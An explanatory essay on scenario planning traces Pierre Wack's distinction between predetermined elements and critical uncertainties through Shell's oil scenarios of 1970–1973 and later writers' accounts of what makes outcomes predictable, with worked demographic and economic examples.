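# Predetermined elements and critical uncertainties in scenario building

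## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Scenario planning is a way for organisations to prepare for a future that nobody can predict. Planners write a small set of scenarios, each an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold, and then ask how their plans would fare in each. They start by listing driving forces, which are developments outside the organisation that shape the outcome of interest, such as interest rates, new laws or new technologies. They then identify which of these are predetermined elements, whose outcomes a person with the right facts can already infer, and which are critical uncertainties, which matter greatly to the decision and whose outcomes are still open.

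The terms come from Pierre Wack, an economist who directed the business environment division in the planning department of the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981. After retiring, he explained the distinction in *Scenarios*, an article for the *Harvard Business Review* (Wack, 1985). Most later practice descends from his team's work. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, cite a US government report's estimate that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed followed or derived from the Shell process.

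### How a scenario set differs from a forecast

A forecast gives one answer, sometimes with a margin of error. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today. That assumption holds for years at a time and then fails at a turning point, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

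A scenario set offers several answers without choosing between them. In *What If?*, a guide for nonprofits from the consultancy Global Business Network, Scearce and Fulton (2004) recommend three or four stories and treat them as hypotheses. They consider a set good if it helps an organisation learn and act, whether or not any story comes true. The number of stories affects how people use them. Shell commonly wrote three in the mid-1970s, but managers tended to take the middle one as a best guess, which turned the set back into a forecast. Wilkinson and Kupers recount that two became the norm from 1989.

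A list of possible numbers is not a scenario set either. Wack criticised studies that offered only an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel. A manager who hears that the price may be high or low does not learn what would raise or lower it, and so has no basis for judgement. Wack wanted planners to work out which forces drive the outcome and which of those forces have already acted.

### Predetermined elements

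Wack defined predetermined elements as events that "have already occurred (or that almost certainly will occur)" and whose effects are still to come. His example was a flood on the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the river's upper basin, the effects will show within two days at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares. People in Benares have about a week's notice because the rain has already fallen.

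The inference rests on rain that someone has already observed and on water running down a known channel, which nobody can stop within the week. The knowledge is useful because there is a delay between the rain and the flood. The example also shows that a single predetermined element settles little. High water is coming to Benares, but nobody can tell from the rain whether the embankments will hold, whether officials will move people in time, or what next year's monsoon will bring.

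The words in brackets widen the definition considerably. Rain that has fallen can be observed, but saying that an event will "almost certainly" happen is a forecast, and someone has to vouch for it. *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, Burt and Wright's article on Wack's legacy, omits the bracketed words, so its definition covers only events that have already happened. This narrower definition is harder to abuse, but it would exclude next summer's monsoon season, which no farmer in the basin doubts will come.

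Wack uses "predetermined" for what a planner can infer from present knowledge. The word can mislead readers who know some philosophy, because it does not imply determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event. A determinist believes that the past has already fixed how a tossed coin will land, but would still list the result as uncertain because nobody can work it out in time. Someone who rejects determinism can still accept that the flood is on its way to Benares. The label therefore depends on what the planner knows. On the day after the rain, an official in Benares can treat the flood as predetermined only after seeing the upstream gauge readings.

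Whether something counts as predetermined also depends on the horizon, or how far ahead the scenarios look. *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, contrasts regulatory timetables with generational change. Both look dependable over a few years, but over a longer period a new government can overturn a regulatory timetable, while people will still age.

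### Critical uncertainties

Wack used the phrase "critical uncertainties" without giving it a formal test. He asked only that planners acknowledge them and study them as hard as the predetermined elements. Under the usual test, a driving force must be important to the question at hand and have an uncertain outcome. Scearce and Fulton turn this test into a ranking exercise, in which planners score each force on importance and uncertainty. The two or three forces that score highest on both are the critical uncertainties, and planners build the scenarios around them.

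A critical uncertainty must be both important to the decision and hard to predict. In the late 1990s the College of Marin, a community college in California, used scenarios to ask whether it should get smaller over the next ten years in order to get stronger. The price of gold over those ten years was very uncertain, but it had almost no bearing on that question, so it would not qualify. The number of local teenagers who would reach college age within a few years mattered a great deal, but planners could estimate it from school registers, so it would not qualify either. Importance depends on the decision, so the same force can be critical for one organisation and unimportant for another.

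Rare shocks are hard to classify with this test. A teaching hospital in Oregon, writing scenarios in the early 1990s, had to consider that the volcano Mount Hood might erupt. An eruption would matter enormously and nobody could predict when it would happen, so it meets both conditions if they are read literally. But Scearce and Fulton classify such events separately, as wild cards, because they say it makes no sense to build a whole strategy around one unpredictable event. The hospital instead prepared a contingency plan for an eruption. In practice, then, an uncertainty counts as open when two or more outcomes are plausible within the period the scenarios cover, and an unlikely event with an unknown date falls outside the scenario framework.

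### What each group does in a set

A household decision shows how planners use the two groups. A couple are wondering whether to spend their savings on an extra room. Their daughter is fifteen and will finish school in three years. The fixed interest rate on their mortgage ends in the same year, on a date set in the contract. Over five years, both of these are predetermined. The couple don't know whether their daughter will live at home while she studies or move to another city, or whether mortgage rates will be high or low when the fixed rate ends.

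Crossing the two uncertainties gives four scenarios. In all four, the daughter finishes school and the fixed rate expires, so the couple should talk to lenders well before it does. The scenarios differ in whether the room is worth the money. If the daughter leaves and rates are high, the couple have an empty room, larger payments and no savings. If she stays and rates are low, they have spent the money well. The colour of their next car is as uncertain as the interest rate, but it isn't in the scenarios because it doesn't affect the decision.

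The training site Mind Tools says that scenarios cannot differ over predetermined elements, because these are bound to be the same in all of them, but their effects can differ. The couple's fixed rate ends in all four scenarios but hurts them in only two. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East makes the same point with plastic waste. In any plausible future for the waste industry, plastics persist in the environment and recycling has material limits. A breakthrough in biodegradable materials would not change either fact, but it would change how much they matter.

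Wilkinson and Kupers report that two-by-two scenario grids were never core to Shell's practice and that Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s, promoted them later at Global Business Network. Wack tried one in an early exercise in France and concluded that combining obvious uncertainties did little to help anyone decide. Yet the grid has become so common that many people take it for his method, and *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of techniques, credits him with creating it. The grid displays critical uncertainties well enough but has no place for predetermined elements, so a team that begins by drawing the axes can easily forget to look for them.

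### Why Wack thought the sorting mattered

Wack held that the future can be forecast only when all of its elements are predetermined. The Ganges flood comes close, because rain, slope and channel together determine when the water arrives. Business conditions hardly ever come close. Wack thought some of their elements are always predetermined, but seldom enough to support a single forecast. A planner can therefore sort the driving forces into predetermined and uncertain ones to find out whether a forecast is warranted. Wack also thought decision makers had a right to know how uncertain their situation was.

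Wack also valued the sorting because it exposes the real uncertainties. At the start of a study almost everything looks uncertain, and the planner can't tell which questions are truly open and which he just doesn't know enough to answer. As Wack's team traced how the forces in the oil business affected one another, they found that some apparently open questions had only one possible answer, because the alternatives required things that could not happen together. Each question they closed this way left a shorter and more accurate list of open ones. The management researchers Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons reached the same interpretation from Wack's private papers. According to Futurescreening's (2015) summary of their article, identifying the predetermined elements uncovers the true uncertainties. A planner who instead starts by asking what is uncertain will collect the uncertainties that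 everyone already talks about.

Wack attached a warning about getting the facts right to his definition. He cited the French writer Paul Valéry's view that a badly observed fact does more harm than bad reasoning, and added that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation. In the Ganges example, the reasoning is simple because water runs downhill. A planner who gets the flood wrong has most likely misread the gauge or doesn't know that engineers have built a dam upstream. Wack gave no count of failed studies to support his claim about errors, so it rests on his experience as a practitioner. It implies that planners should focus on checking that the supposed event has happened and that nothing will prevent its expected effect.

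### Kahn before Wack, and the textbooks after

The American strategist Herman Kahn had worked with something similar before Wack. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that people sometimes call Kahn a father of scenario analysis. In the late 1940s, at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, he began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to *The man who saw the future*, a strategy+business profile of Wack, Leo Rosten, a film-world acquaintance of Kahn's, suggested the name "scenarios". Wack and his Shell colleague Ted Newland later sought Kahn out.

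Kahn treated the settled part of the future as a list of trends. *Toward the Year 2000* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) names thirteen, among them population growth, urbanisation, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and a growing capability for mass destruction. Kahn and Wiener extended these trends into a "surprise-free" projection, one that would seem less surprising than any other specific possibility, and then described variations on it. They wrote that the trends seemed very likely to continue for at least thirty-three years, though some might level off or recede after that. Later accounts, including one in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, put it more strongly and say that Kahn looked for "inevitable" trends. Kahn and Wiener relied mainly on a trend's long record, which in many cases ran back centuries, whereas Wack wanted an event and a chain of consequences leading from it.

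A separate school grew up in France around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, who were more concerned with what ought to happen. Wack and Newland knew both traditions. They asked first that a scenario be plausible, and avoided both the probabilities that American planners attached to scenarios and the French interest in desirable futures. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, still trace the standard method to both Kahn and Wack.

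Textbooks then introduced the distinction to a wider public. *The Art of the Long View* (Schwartz, 1996), first published in 1991, taught general readers techniques that originated at Shell. Kees van der Heijden, who took over Shell's scenario team in 1988, published *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation* in 1996. In *Scenario Planning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Paul Schoemaker built scenarios from "basic trends" and uncertainties, a pairing close to Wack's but in plainer terms.

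Predetermined elements have received less attention than critical uncertainties. Burt and Wright complain that both managers and scholars have neglected them. The definition has also become looser. Scearce and Fulton define a predetermined element as any force that is relatively certain over the chosen period, and their examples include predictable cuts in public spending. The Ganges flood is predetermined because the rain has already fallen, but a legislature that plans to cut a budget can change its mind. A planner who treats the two alike is relying on people to do what they have announced.

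## How Shell's planners sorted the oil market, 1970–1973

In the late 1960s Shell planned with a computer system that covered six years and assumed steady growth. Six years is short for a company that builds refineries, so Shell also commissioned studies reaching to the year 2000 and asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead. Wack reports they found that spare capacity to produce crude oil would soon vanish, buyers would lose their power over the price, and the Middle East would have to supply whatever other regions could not. They also found that the Gulf states would not let their output rise as high as the demand forecasts required. If these findings were right, plans that assumed steady growth were wrong, and in 1971 Shell began to try scenarios alongside the old system.

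### Two sets that gave managers nothing to act on

Wack had already tried the method at Shell's French subsidiary, using two uncertainties. The first was how much natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, France would have. The second was whether France would loosen rules that favoured national oil companies and limited Shell's market share, as European Community policy might require. Combining the two gave four scenarios. Planning each one in the usual detail would have almost quadrupled the work, for little benefit. Shell should expand if gas was scarce and the market open, but hold back if gas was plentiful and the market closed. The scenarios gave it no reason to prepare for one of these futures rather than the other.

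The first global set, in 1971, was more elaborate. Scenario I kept the growth forecast from the old planning system. In Scenario II, members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) tripled their tax on oil when the Teheran agreement, which fixed it, came up for renegotiation in 1975, and the world economy slowed. In Scenario III, the economy grew half as fast as in Scenario I, and in Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power took business away from oil. Producers raised their tax in 1975 in all four scenarios, an early hint that part of the future might already be settled.

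Each scenario was internally consistent and included numbers, but Shell's top managers did not know what to do with them. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, a history drawn from Wack's papers and British government records, counts three scenarios in the June 1971 presentation and agrees that it prompted little action. Wack did not attribute this to a fear of risk, since the same managers routinely decided whether to stake $5 million or $50 million on exploration that might find nothing. For those decisions, they could judge the theories, survey data and comparisons with similar rock that geologists gave them. In the scenarios, the tax might triple or might rise by less, and the managers had no way to tell which.

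Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, gives a less tidy account. He became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, too late for these presentations, but he quotes from the internal papers. In one from January 1971, the planners considered no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 or $3.50 by 1985. He also cites Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, who later recalled that the early work had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973, although the future of nuclear power was one of the open questions, Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the share in 1981.

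### What the producers would want

For the next round the planners asked what the main groups in the oil market would want to do. They began with the producing countries and examined them one at a time.

For Iran, the planners looked at the reserve-to-production ratio, which is a country's known reserves divided by its annual output, or the number of years the oil would last at the current rate. A country with 60 billion barrels that pumps 1.5 billion a year has forty years' supply, which falls to twenty if it doubles its output and finds nothing new. The planners expected Iran's discoveries to exceed its production for five years and then fall short of it for the next five. The ratio dropped quickly in all four of the 1971 scenarios, even the one with low growth. They concluded that Iran would stop trying to sell more oil, would push for a higher price instead, and might cut production.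 Wack thought that he and his colleagues would do the same in Iran's place, so the conclusion did not depend on Iran being hostile to the West. Because it held in every scenario, it no longer belonged among the uncertainties.

Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but unless growth was low it would earn more than it could usefully spend. The oil companies estimated that the Saudis would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985. The planners did not believe that a Saudi government could agree to this in good conscience. The Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, made the same argument in remarks that the trade press carried in February 1972. He thought it more profitable to leave crude in the ground than to bank the money while currencies lost value.

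The team then sorted the exporters by how much oil they had and by how much revenue they could put to use, which it called absorptive capacity.

| | Limited absorptive capacity | Ample absorptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited reserves** | Libya, Qatar | Algeria, Venezuela, Indonesia |
| **Ample reserves** | Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi, Kuwait | Iran, Iraq, Nigeria |

To meet the forecast demand, some exporter needed both the oil and a reason to sell it quickly. Wack wrote that no nation had both. If Indonesia, with its large population and great need for money, had owned Saudi Arabia's reserves, the forecast growth might have happened. Yet his own chart puts Iran, Iraq and Nigeria in the box for countries with both. The claim still holds for Iran because of the falling ratio, since reserves that looked ample in 1971 would look much less so by 1980. For Nigeria, the planners thought poor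 discoveries might weaken the wish to produce. Wack's article has no such argument for Iraq. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history based on Shell's scenario archive, reports that the scenarios treated Iran, like Saudi Arabia, as unable to absorb its oil revenues. By that account Iran had no reason to sell quickly, which contradicts its place on the chart.

### Why nothing would relieve the pressure

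The planners also examined how fast the consuming countries' need for imported oil was growing. For many years it had risen by about 1 million barrels a day each year, and later by about 2 million. They expected much larger increases from the mid-1970s. In the United States, domestic oil production had peaked early, and natural gas had covered the growth in energy use until 1972, when gas production levelled off because regulation held the price down. Companies were not developing new coal because they expected nuclear power to take the market, but too few nuclear plants were running, so further growth had to be met with imported oil. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and its demand for oil by some 20%, enough to double demand in less than four years.

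A high price normally attracts substitutes, but the planners found that these would come too late. Even a crash programme on a wartime scale would deliver no alternative fuel before the 1980s. Coal and nuclear power could replace oil in power stations and large industrial boilers, but the exporters considered these low-value markets and were glad to lose them. Replacing oil in heating meant turning coal into gas or electricity at high cost, and replacing it in transport would cost even more.

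A high price would not bring out more oil either, because for some years at least, it would suit the main exporters to produce less as the price rose. Suppose a government can use $10 million a day. It must sell 5 million barrels a day to earn that at $2 a barrel, but only 1 million at $10. Wack called this negative supply elasticity.

Some of these findings were more certain than others. Engineers know how long it takes to build a power station, so the delay in developing other fuels was nearly as certain as the fallen rain in Wack's Ganges example. The claim that Iran and Saudi Arabia would hold back production was less certain, because the planners inferred what the two governments would choose from their interests. The planners may have overrated the problem of absorbing revenue. Jefferson says that many people at Shell, including his non-economist colleagues on the scenario team, expected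 the exporters with the largest surpluses to struggle to recycle the money through the world economy, but these countries had no serious trouble doing so after the price rose. A country that can invest its surplus abroad has less reason to leave oil in the ground, although Yamani's worry about falling currencies still applied.

### The A and B families and the three miracles

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios to top management, in two families. In the A family, oil supply would fall short because by 1976 most exporters would be producing at their technical limit and the rest would not want to produce more. The planners timed the disruption to coincide with the 1975 renegotiation of the Teheran agreement. The three A scenarios shared the same shortage but differed in who dealt with it. Private companies did in A1, governments did in A2, and nobody did in A3, where an energy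 crisis followed.

The team thought the A family the most likely outcome, but it contradicted most of Shell's managers, who believed the company should keep drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers. The planners therefore wrote the B family, in which there was somehow enough energy, to show what would have to happen for the managers to be right. B1 required about ten years of low economic growth, but the economy was starting to boom and no government would knowingly accept the unemployment. In B2, producers and consumers made timely concessions to each other, and the world muddled through. The planners could not justify B2 rationally but kept it because the worst does not always happen.

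The planners called B3 the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was geological. To meet the demand forecast for 1985, Saudi Arabia would have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves required of it, but only a very small chance that all of them would. Wack gives no figure for the joint chance and does not say how many provinces there were. If there were five, for example, and success in one had no bearing on success in the others, the chance of success in all five would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 410. Better exploration methods would help in every province at once, so the true figure would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 30%, the chance for a single province.

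The second miracle was political. All the major producers, including those with no use for the extra money, would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that there would be no war in the region, natural disaster or unexpected peak in demand. In earlier, minor crises, other fields had always been able to supply more oil, but in B3 there was no spare capacity.

Top management took notice of the B family and decided to use scenario planning in the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. The planners then presented both families to the next level of managers and thought they had won many of them over. Over the following months they found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack does not say how he arrived at this figure, but he had no obvious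 reason to understate his own influence. The finding shocked the planners, who had been trying to produce a good document and now set out to change how managers pictured their business.

### What stayed open in 1973

By 1973, according to Wack, the team regarded the disruption itself as predetermined and had dropped the B family. Low growth was out of the question in a boom, the miracles remained implausible, and talks with governments had convinced the planners that governments would react only after the event. The disruption could be delayed only if someone discovered oil on the scale of the Middle East in a country that could use the revenue, or if the consuming countries seized control of the producers. The team ruled out both.

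The planners did not know how soon the disruption would come, how far the price would rise or how governments and companies would react. They ran three simulations, with the shock coming before, during and after the next cyclical downturn. These led Shell to prepare for a much deeper slump than it would otherwise have expected. The planners also described two types of government, one that would leave the adjustment to the market and one that would direct it. They expected West Germany to be closer to the first type and France to the second.

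The planners also added two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions. The disruption came five years late in one and fifteen years late in the other, the typical times needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay off its cost. The planners used the phantoms to measure regret, or how much worse a decision turns out than the best choice in hindsight. For example, if Shell cancels a refinery because it expects a shortage and the shortage comes on time, it has avoided paying for a plant it cannot fill. If the shortage comes five years late, the refinery would have opened just as demand faltered, so Shell has little to regret. If it comes fifteen years late, the refinery would have had time to pay for itself, and Shell has lost those sales to a competitor. Wack gives no figures for regret, but the exercise let managers who doubted the planners see what Shell would lose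 if it believed them and they were wrong.

### The embargo and the war

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Arab oil producers cut production and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. The crisis came about two years before the date in the A family of scenarios, and none of Shell's scenarios had pointed to a war that autumn.

The planners had, however, allowed for "accidents", their term for political or physical incidents that interrupt supply. Wack compared these with typhoons in the Philippines, where a builder knows that a storm will hit the roof but not when. With no spare capacity, any serious interruption would drive up the price, and one was likely within a few years. The planners could infer this much, but it was luck that the interruption came in 1973, within months of their warnings.

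In *Waiting for the Energy Crisis*, Madureira asks whether anyone came close to anticipating the crisis and examines three possible triggers: Egypt's readiness to go to war and enlist the oil producers, the Arab interest in conserving oil, and a market imbalance that prices had been slow to reflect. Shell's planners had analysed the interest in conservation and the market imbalance in detail. They had covered Egypt's readiness to go to war, which set off the events of October, only under the general heading of accidents.

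They also underestimated the price. strategy+business says that during 1972 and early 1973 the team warned of a rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and that the price reached $13 by 1975. But the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book, which Jefferson cites, was only $6.15, less than half the 1975 price. Jefferson's figure deserves more weight because it comes from a dated internal document. He also says he had suggested $10 to $12 to Sir David Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, but his word is the only evidence for this.

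The documents also cast doubt on Wack's recollection that the team already saw the disruption as predetermined. In May 1973 Shell's planners issued a paper, mainly about the danger to industrialised economies, that contained a single scenario of an oil crisis. They urged governments to attend to it but, as Jefferson reports, accepted that it was "an extreme assumption".

The date of the most famous image, the rapids, is also disputed. In Wack's account, the 1973 scenarios showed Shell as a canoeist who hears white water around the bend and must prepare for "the rapids". Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that it appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Turnbull illustrates the September 1972 presentation with a river diagram from that 1974 book. The image may therefore be a product of hindsight, but the planners gave the warning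 before the war, in the January book and the May paper. In all three A scenarios in the January book, they expected a break in the price and availability of oil before 1980.

### How much Shell saw that others did not

Much of the diagnosis was common knowledge. Andersson notes that BP had foreseen in a 1967 study that OPEC would restrict supply, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. People outside the oil industry had noticed too. A letter of August 1972, preserved with Milwaukee Road Archives' *The Middle East squeeze on the oil giants*, came with a press article on the oil companies' crumbling power. The writer proposed that the Milwaukee Road, an American railway, should raise the yearly increase in diesel prices assumed in its plans from 3.5% to 5%. The writer was right to expect faster increases, but at 5% a year a price takes fourteen years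 to double. Shell's planners had gone further by working out why the pressure would not ease gradually. No exporter wanted to fill the gap, and other fuels would not arrive in time.

Historians disagree about how much credit the planners deserve. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, writes that Jefferson, Wilkinson and Kupers have exposed the "urban legend" that scenarios enabled Shell to anticipate the crisis. This goes further than what these insiders write elsewhere. Wilkinson and Kupers say in their article that the team had envisioned the turmoil of the 1970s to some extent, and Jefferson says that events turned out much as he and Barran had expected. Fosbrook is more persuasive about how the story spread. Business journalists and publishers built up Wack's reputation as a visionary from 1989 onwards. Former Shell planners assembled the only public archive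 of the scenarios. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but replies that Wack's papers show his forecasts influenced the company. He also finds signs in British government files that scenario thinking influenced Edward Heath's government, though Wack's part was indirect. These files are valuable evidence because no Shell planner chose what went into them.

Turnbull and Andersson both argue that Shell used the scenarios to influence governments as well as to inform its own managers. By 1973 it feared that both producers and consumers would adopt extreme policies, and it wanted governments to promote energy saving instead. Shell therefore had a motive to make the danger sound certain, which is another reason to rely on the papers written before October 1973 rather than on later recollections.

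The financial benefit is harder to establish. *strategy+business* credits the energy-crisis scenarios with helping Shell prosper more than its rivals. It notes that *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the industry for its weak finances in the late 1960s, and that Shell later became one of the two leading companies. But Wack's scenarios cannot explain the success of the other, Exxon. Fosbrook considers any direct link between the scenarios and Shell's profits questionable. A fair estimate would also have to subtract Shell's losses on the reactor business it bought in 1973.

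## What can make an outcome predetermined

Shell's planners had relied on construction times to show that new fuels would arrive late, and on Iran's falling reserves to show that the country would not keep increasing its oil sales. Later writers tried to list the kinds of reasons that can support such claims. Peter Schwartz, in *The Art of the Long View*, looked for phenomena that change slowly. Japan in Canada's reader review of the book gives the example of people who are sure to reach a certain age by a certain date. In McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* (2009), Charles Roxburgh listed four kinds of predetermined outcome: demographic trends, economic action and reaction, the reversal of unsustainable trends, and scheduled events. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in December 2025, Cynthia Selin proposed five "lenses" for finding certainties: material and physical conditions,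 expert knowledge, time and past commitments, politics and economics, and norms and culture. Burt and Wright traced predetermined elements to systemic structures, the factors and actors that together drive change.

These writers agree most closely about population, which Schwartz, Roxburgh and Selin all include. One reason may be that populations have a great deal of inertia, which van der Heijden, in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, considers the most important source of predictability apart from the laws of nature. But inertia wears off with time, he adds, so a claim that depends on it holds only up to some horizon.

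### Stocks that change slowly

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the homes in a town. It changes only as items enter or leave, so if the yearly flows are small compared with the stock, next year's total will be close to this year's. *Spinning the Future* (Flower, 1997), a summary of Schwartz's method by a journalist who was then writing a book with him, gives local housing and population patterns as examples.

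Suppose a planner expects a town with 100,000 homes to build 1,000 a year and demolish 200. The planner will forecast 108,000 homes in ten years. If builders actually put up 2,000 a year, the town will have 118,000. The planner's estimate of the building rate was half the true figure, but the forecast of total homes was less than a tenth too low. Over fifty years the same mistake matters far more, because the town would have 190,000 homes instead of 140,000.

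A stock can stop being predictable sooner if a large flow suddenly changes it, as when an earthquake destroys in a minute homes that took decades to build. The stock may also be much easier to predict than things that depend on it. House prices can jump while the number of homes barely changes, because buyers can change their minds in a week but builders need a year or more to respond.

Selin includes the carbon accumulating in the atmosphere among the certainties whose consequences are still to come. A country that cuts its emissions today adds less carbon but removes none of what is already there. This inertia makes quick change difficult, which is often why a planner needs to know about it.

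### What is already in the pipeline

Some outcomes are predictable because a process of known length has already begun. Most of the doctors who will qualify in a country three years from now are already in medical school, and a planner can estimate their number from enrolment figures and the usual drop-out rate. The opening of a data centre under construction is predictable for the same reason, although its owner can still halt the work.

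The Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a training manual for scenario planners, describes predetermined elements as "already in the pipeline." Its main example is the number of people over 65 in a country ten years from now. All of them are at least 55 today, so a census can count them.

The arithmetic is simplest for a single year of age, which demographers call a cohort. The number of 30-year-olds in a country twenty years from now is:

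30-year-olds in twenty years = 10-year-olds today − deaths + net migration

Suppose a country has 800,000 ten-year-olds, and 1% of them, or 8,000, die before they turn 30. If 60,000 more people of that age arrive than leave, the country will have 852,000 thirty-year-olds. If 60,000 more leave than arrive, it will have 732,000. Doubling the deaths would change either total by only 8,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from migration, which a government can alter by changing its visa rules. The claim that the number of thirty-year-olds is predetermined is therefore strong for a country that few people enter or leave, and much weaker for one such as a Gulf state, where foreign workers make up most of the population.

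For births in that same year, a planner can estimate the number of potential mothers but not how many children they will have. Most mothers will then be between 20 and 39, so they are girls under 20 today. If the country has 400,000 girls at each age, it will have about 8 million women in this age group, ignoring deaths and migration. There will be 640,000 births if 80 in every 1,000 of these women give birth each year, but only 400,000 if 50 do. Over twenty years these rates amount to 1.6 and 1.0 children per woman, and fertility in today's rich countries spans more than that range.

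By the same reasoning, a planner can count future 30-year-olds up to thirty years ahead. The number forty years ahead depends on births that will happen ten years from now. For children starting school at five, the limit is five years, much shorter than the fifty-year life of the buildings an education ministry wants to plan.

Roxburgh heads his account "Demography is destiny" and says that the uncertainties, such as longer lives, are marginal. This is fair for the number of older people over a decade or two, but too strong for the size of a whole population over fifty years, which includes several decades of children nobody has yet decided to have. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Four Surprises Global Demography* (2004) is more skeptical and expects demographers' predictive powers to stay limited as long as human desires shape population.

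Claims about ageing often mix predetermined and uncertain elements. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The century ahead* explains that a population ages only if people both live long and have few children. The number of over-65s in fifty years depends on people already alive, but their share of the population also depends on later births. Flower says the ageing of the US population will have a similar effect in any scenario. He was writing about the coming decades, and the claim becomes less certain the further ahead it is applied.

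### Physical and institutional constraints

A constraint rules out some outcomes, but it makes an outcome predetermined only if it leaves a single possibility, or a range so narrow that the differences do not affect the decision. Selin illustrates physical constraints with Trader Joe's, an American grocery chain. However much customers want new shops and products, the company can sell only what farmers can grow and what ports and refrigerated transport can deliver.

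Suppose a grocer has 280 shops and its refrigerated depots can supply 300. A new depot takes four years to build, so in two years the grocer cannot be supplying 400 shops from its own depots, but it may have 300, or it may have closed some. This limit does little to help a planner predict whether a rival's home town will get a new shop. It would matter much more to a supplier deciding whether to double its output for this grocer.

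Physical constraints can also loosen. The grocer might rent space in another company's depot or sell more food that needs no refrigeration. Before treating a limit as fixed, a planner has to consider substitutes as well as construction times, as Shell's team did for oil.

Laws and institutions can restrict outcomes as firmly as depots do, but people have to keep enforcing them. In banking, Selin treats capital requirements and regulatory oversight as part of the industry's core structure, and swings in the value of cryptocurrencies as surface turbulence. A bank planning for next year can reasonably assume that it will still have to hold capital against its loans. Over fifteen years, that assumption depends on several governments and their regulators. Selin observes that people have recently challenged courts, regulatory regimes and democratic processes that planners used to consider immovable.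 Rules that last because powerful groups benefit from them can fail when those groups lose power or change their minds.

Her remaining lenses concern what experts accept as true and what a culture takes for granted. A company that wants to sell synthetic meat, for instance, may have sound safety data and still meet resistance from customers who trust food they think of as natural. This resistance is a good reason to expect slow acceptance, but it does not establish how many people will be eating synthetic meat in ten years. Unlike the rain in Wack's Ganges example, it is not an event whose consequences are already on their way. Selin's list covers things that resist change, which is a broader category than Wack's. She warns that some of the certainties found this way may be less fixed than people assume.

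### Scheduled events

Contracts and laws often set dates years in advance. Roxburgh thinks planners overlook these dates because planning exercises usually look no more than 12 to 18 months ahead. He recommends searching for important events two to five years away.

His main example is the American mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis. Many borrowers had adjustable-rate mortgages, which charged a low introductory rate for three years and then reset to a higher one. Lenders sold the most in 2005 and 2006, so anyone who knew this could add three years and expect a wave of resets in 2008 and 2009. On a $200,000 loan, for example, a reset from 4% to 7% would add $6,000 a year in interest.

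The reset dates alone do not support Roxburgh's conclusion that something bad was bound to happen to the economy in 2008. Borrowers could escape a reset by refinancing if lenders were willing and their homes were still worth enough. If market interest rates had fallen far enough, the reset rate might have been no higher than the original. The contracts fixed when many households would face a change in their payments, but whether that led to a crisis depended on house prices, interest rates and the condition of the banks. Roxburgh was also writing after the crash, and he names no planner who had used the reset dates to predict it. He accepts that a company might have known about the resets without knowing when the market would react to them.

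The people bound by a schedule can change it. Lenders can extend an introductory rate, and a parliament can postpone the date a law takes effect. Events can also overtake a schedule. Shell's planners had based their timing on the renegotiation of the Teheran agreement, but the 1973 embargo came first.

### Feedback in the structure of a system

Feedback occurs when the result of a change acts back on its cause. In the familiar case Roxburgh uses, a jump in demand raises the price of a good. The higher price puts off some buyers and attracts more producers, and eventually demand, the price or both fall. He considers this reaction as certain as one in physics.

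A delay in the feedback can let a planner see a reversal coming. Suppose office rents in a city are rising and ten developers each start a tower that takes three years to build. No new space opens for three years, so rents keep rising and more developers start towers. When the buildings open, the city has too many offices and rents fall. A planner who counts the cranes and knows the construction time can foresee the glut while rents are still rising. The glut may never come if developers notice each other's plans and cancel their own, or if a large employer moves to the city.

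Burt and Wright have this kind of interaction in mind when they trace predetermined elements to systemic structures. No single tower causes the glut, and a planner who studied the developers one at a time would miss it. Burt and Wright's explanation also helps show how people can overlook something in plain sight. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, found that people who discussed past events while building scenarios came to understand events they had seen but had not made sense of. They had lacked an account of how the events fitted together, which is a different problem from the poor observation that Wack warned about.

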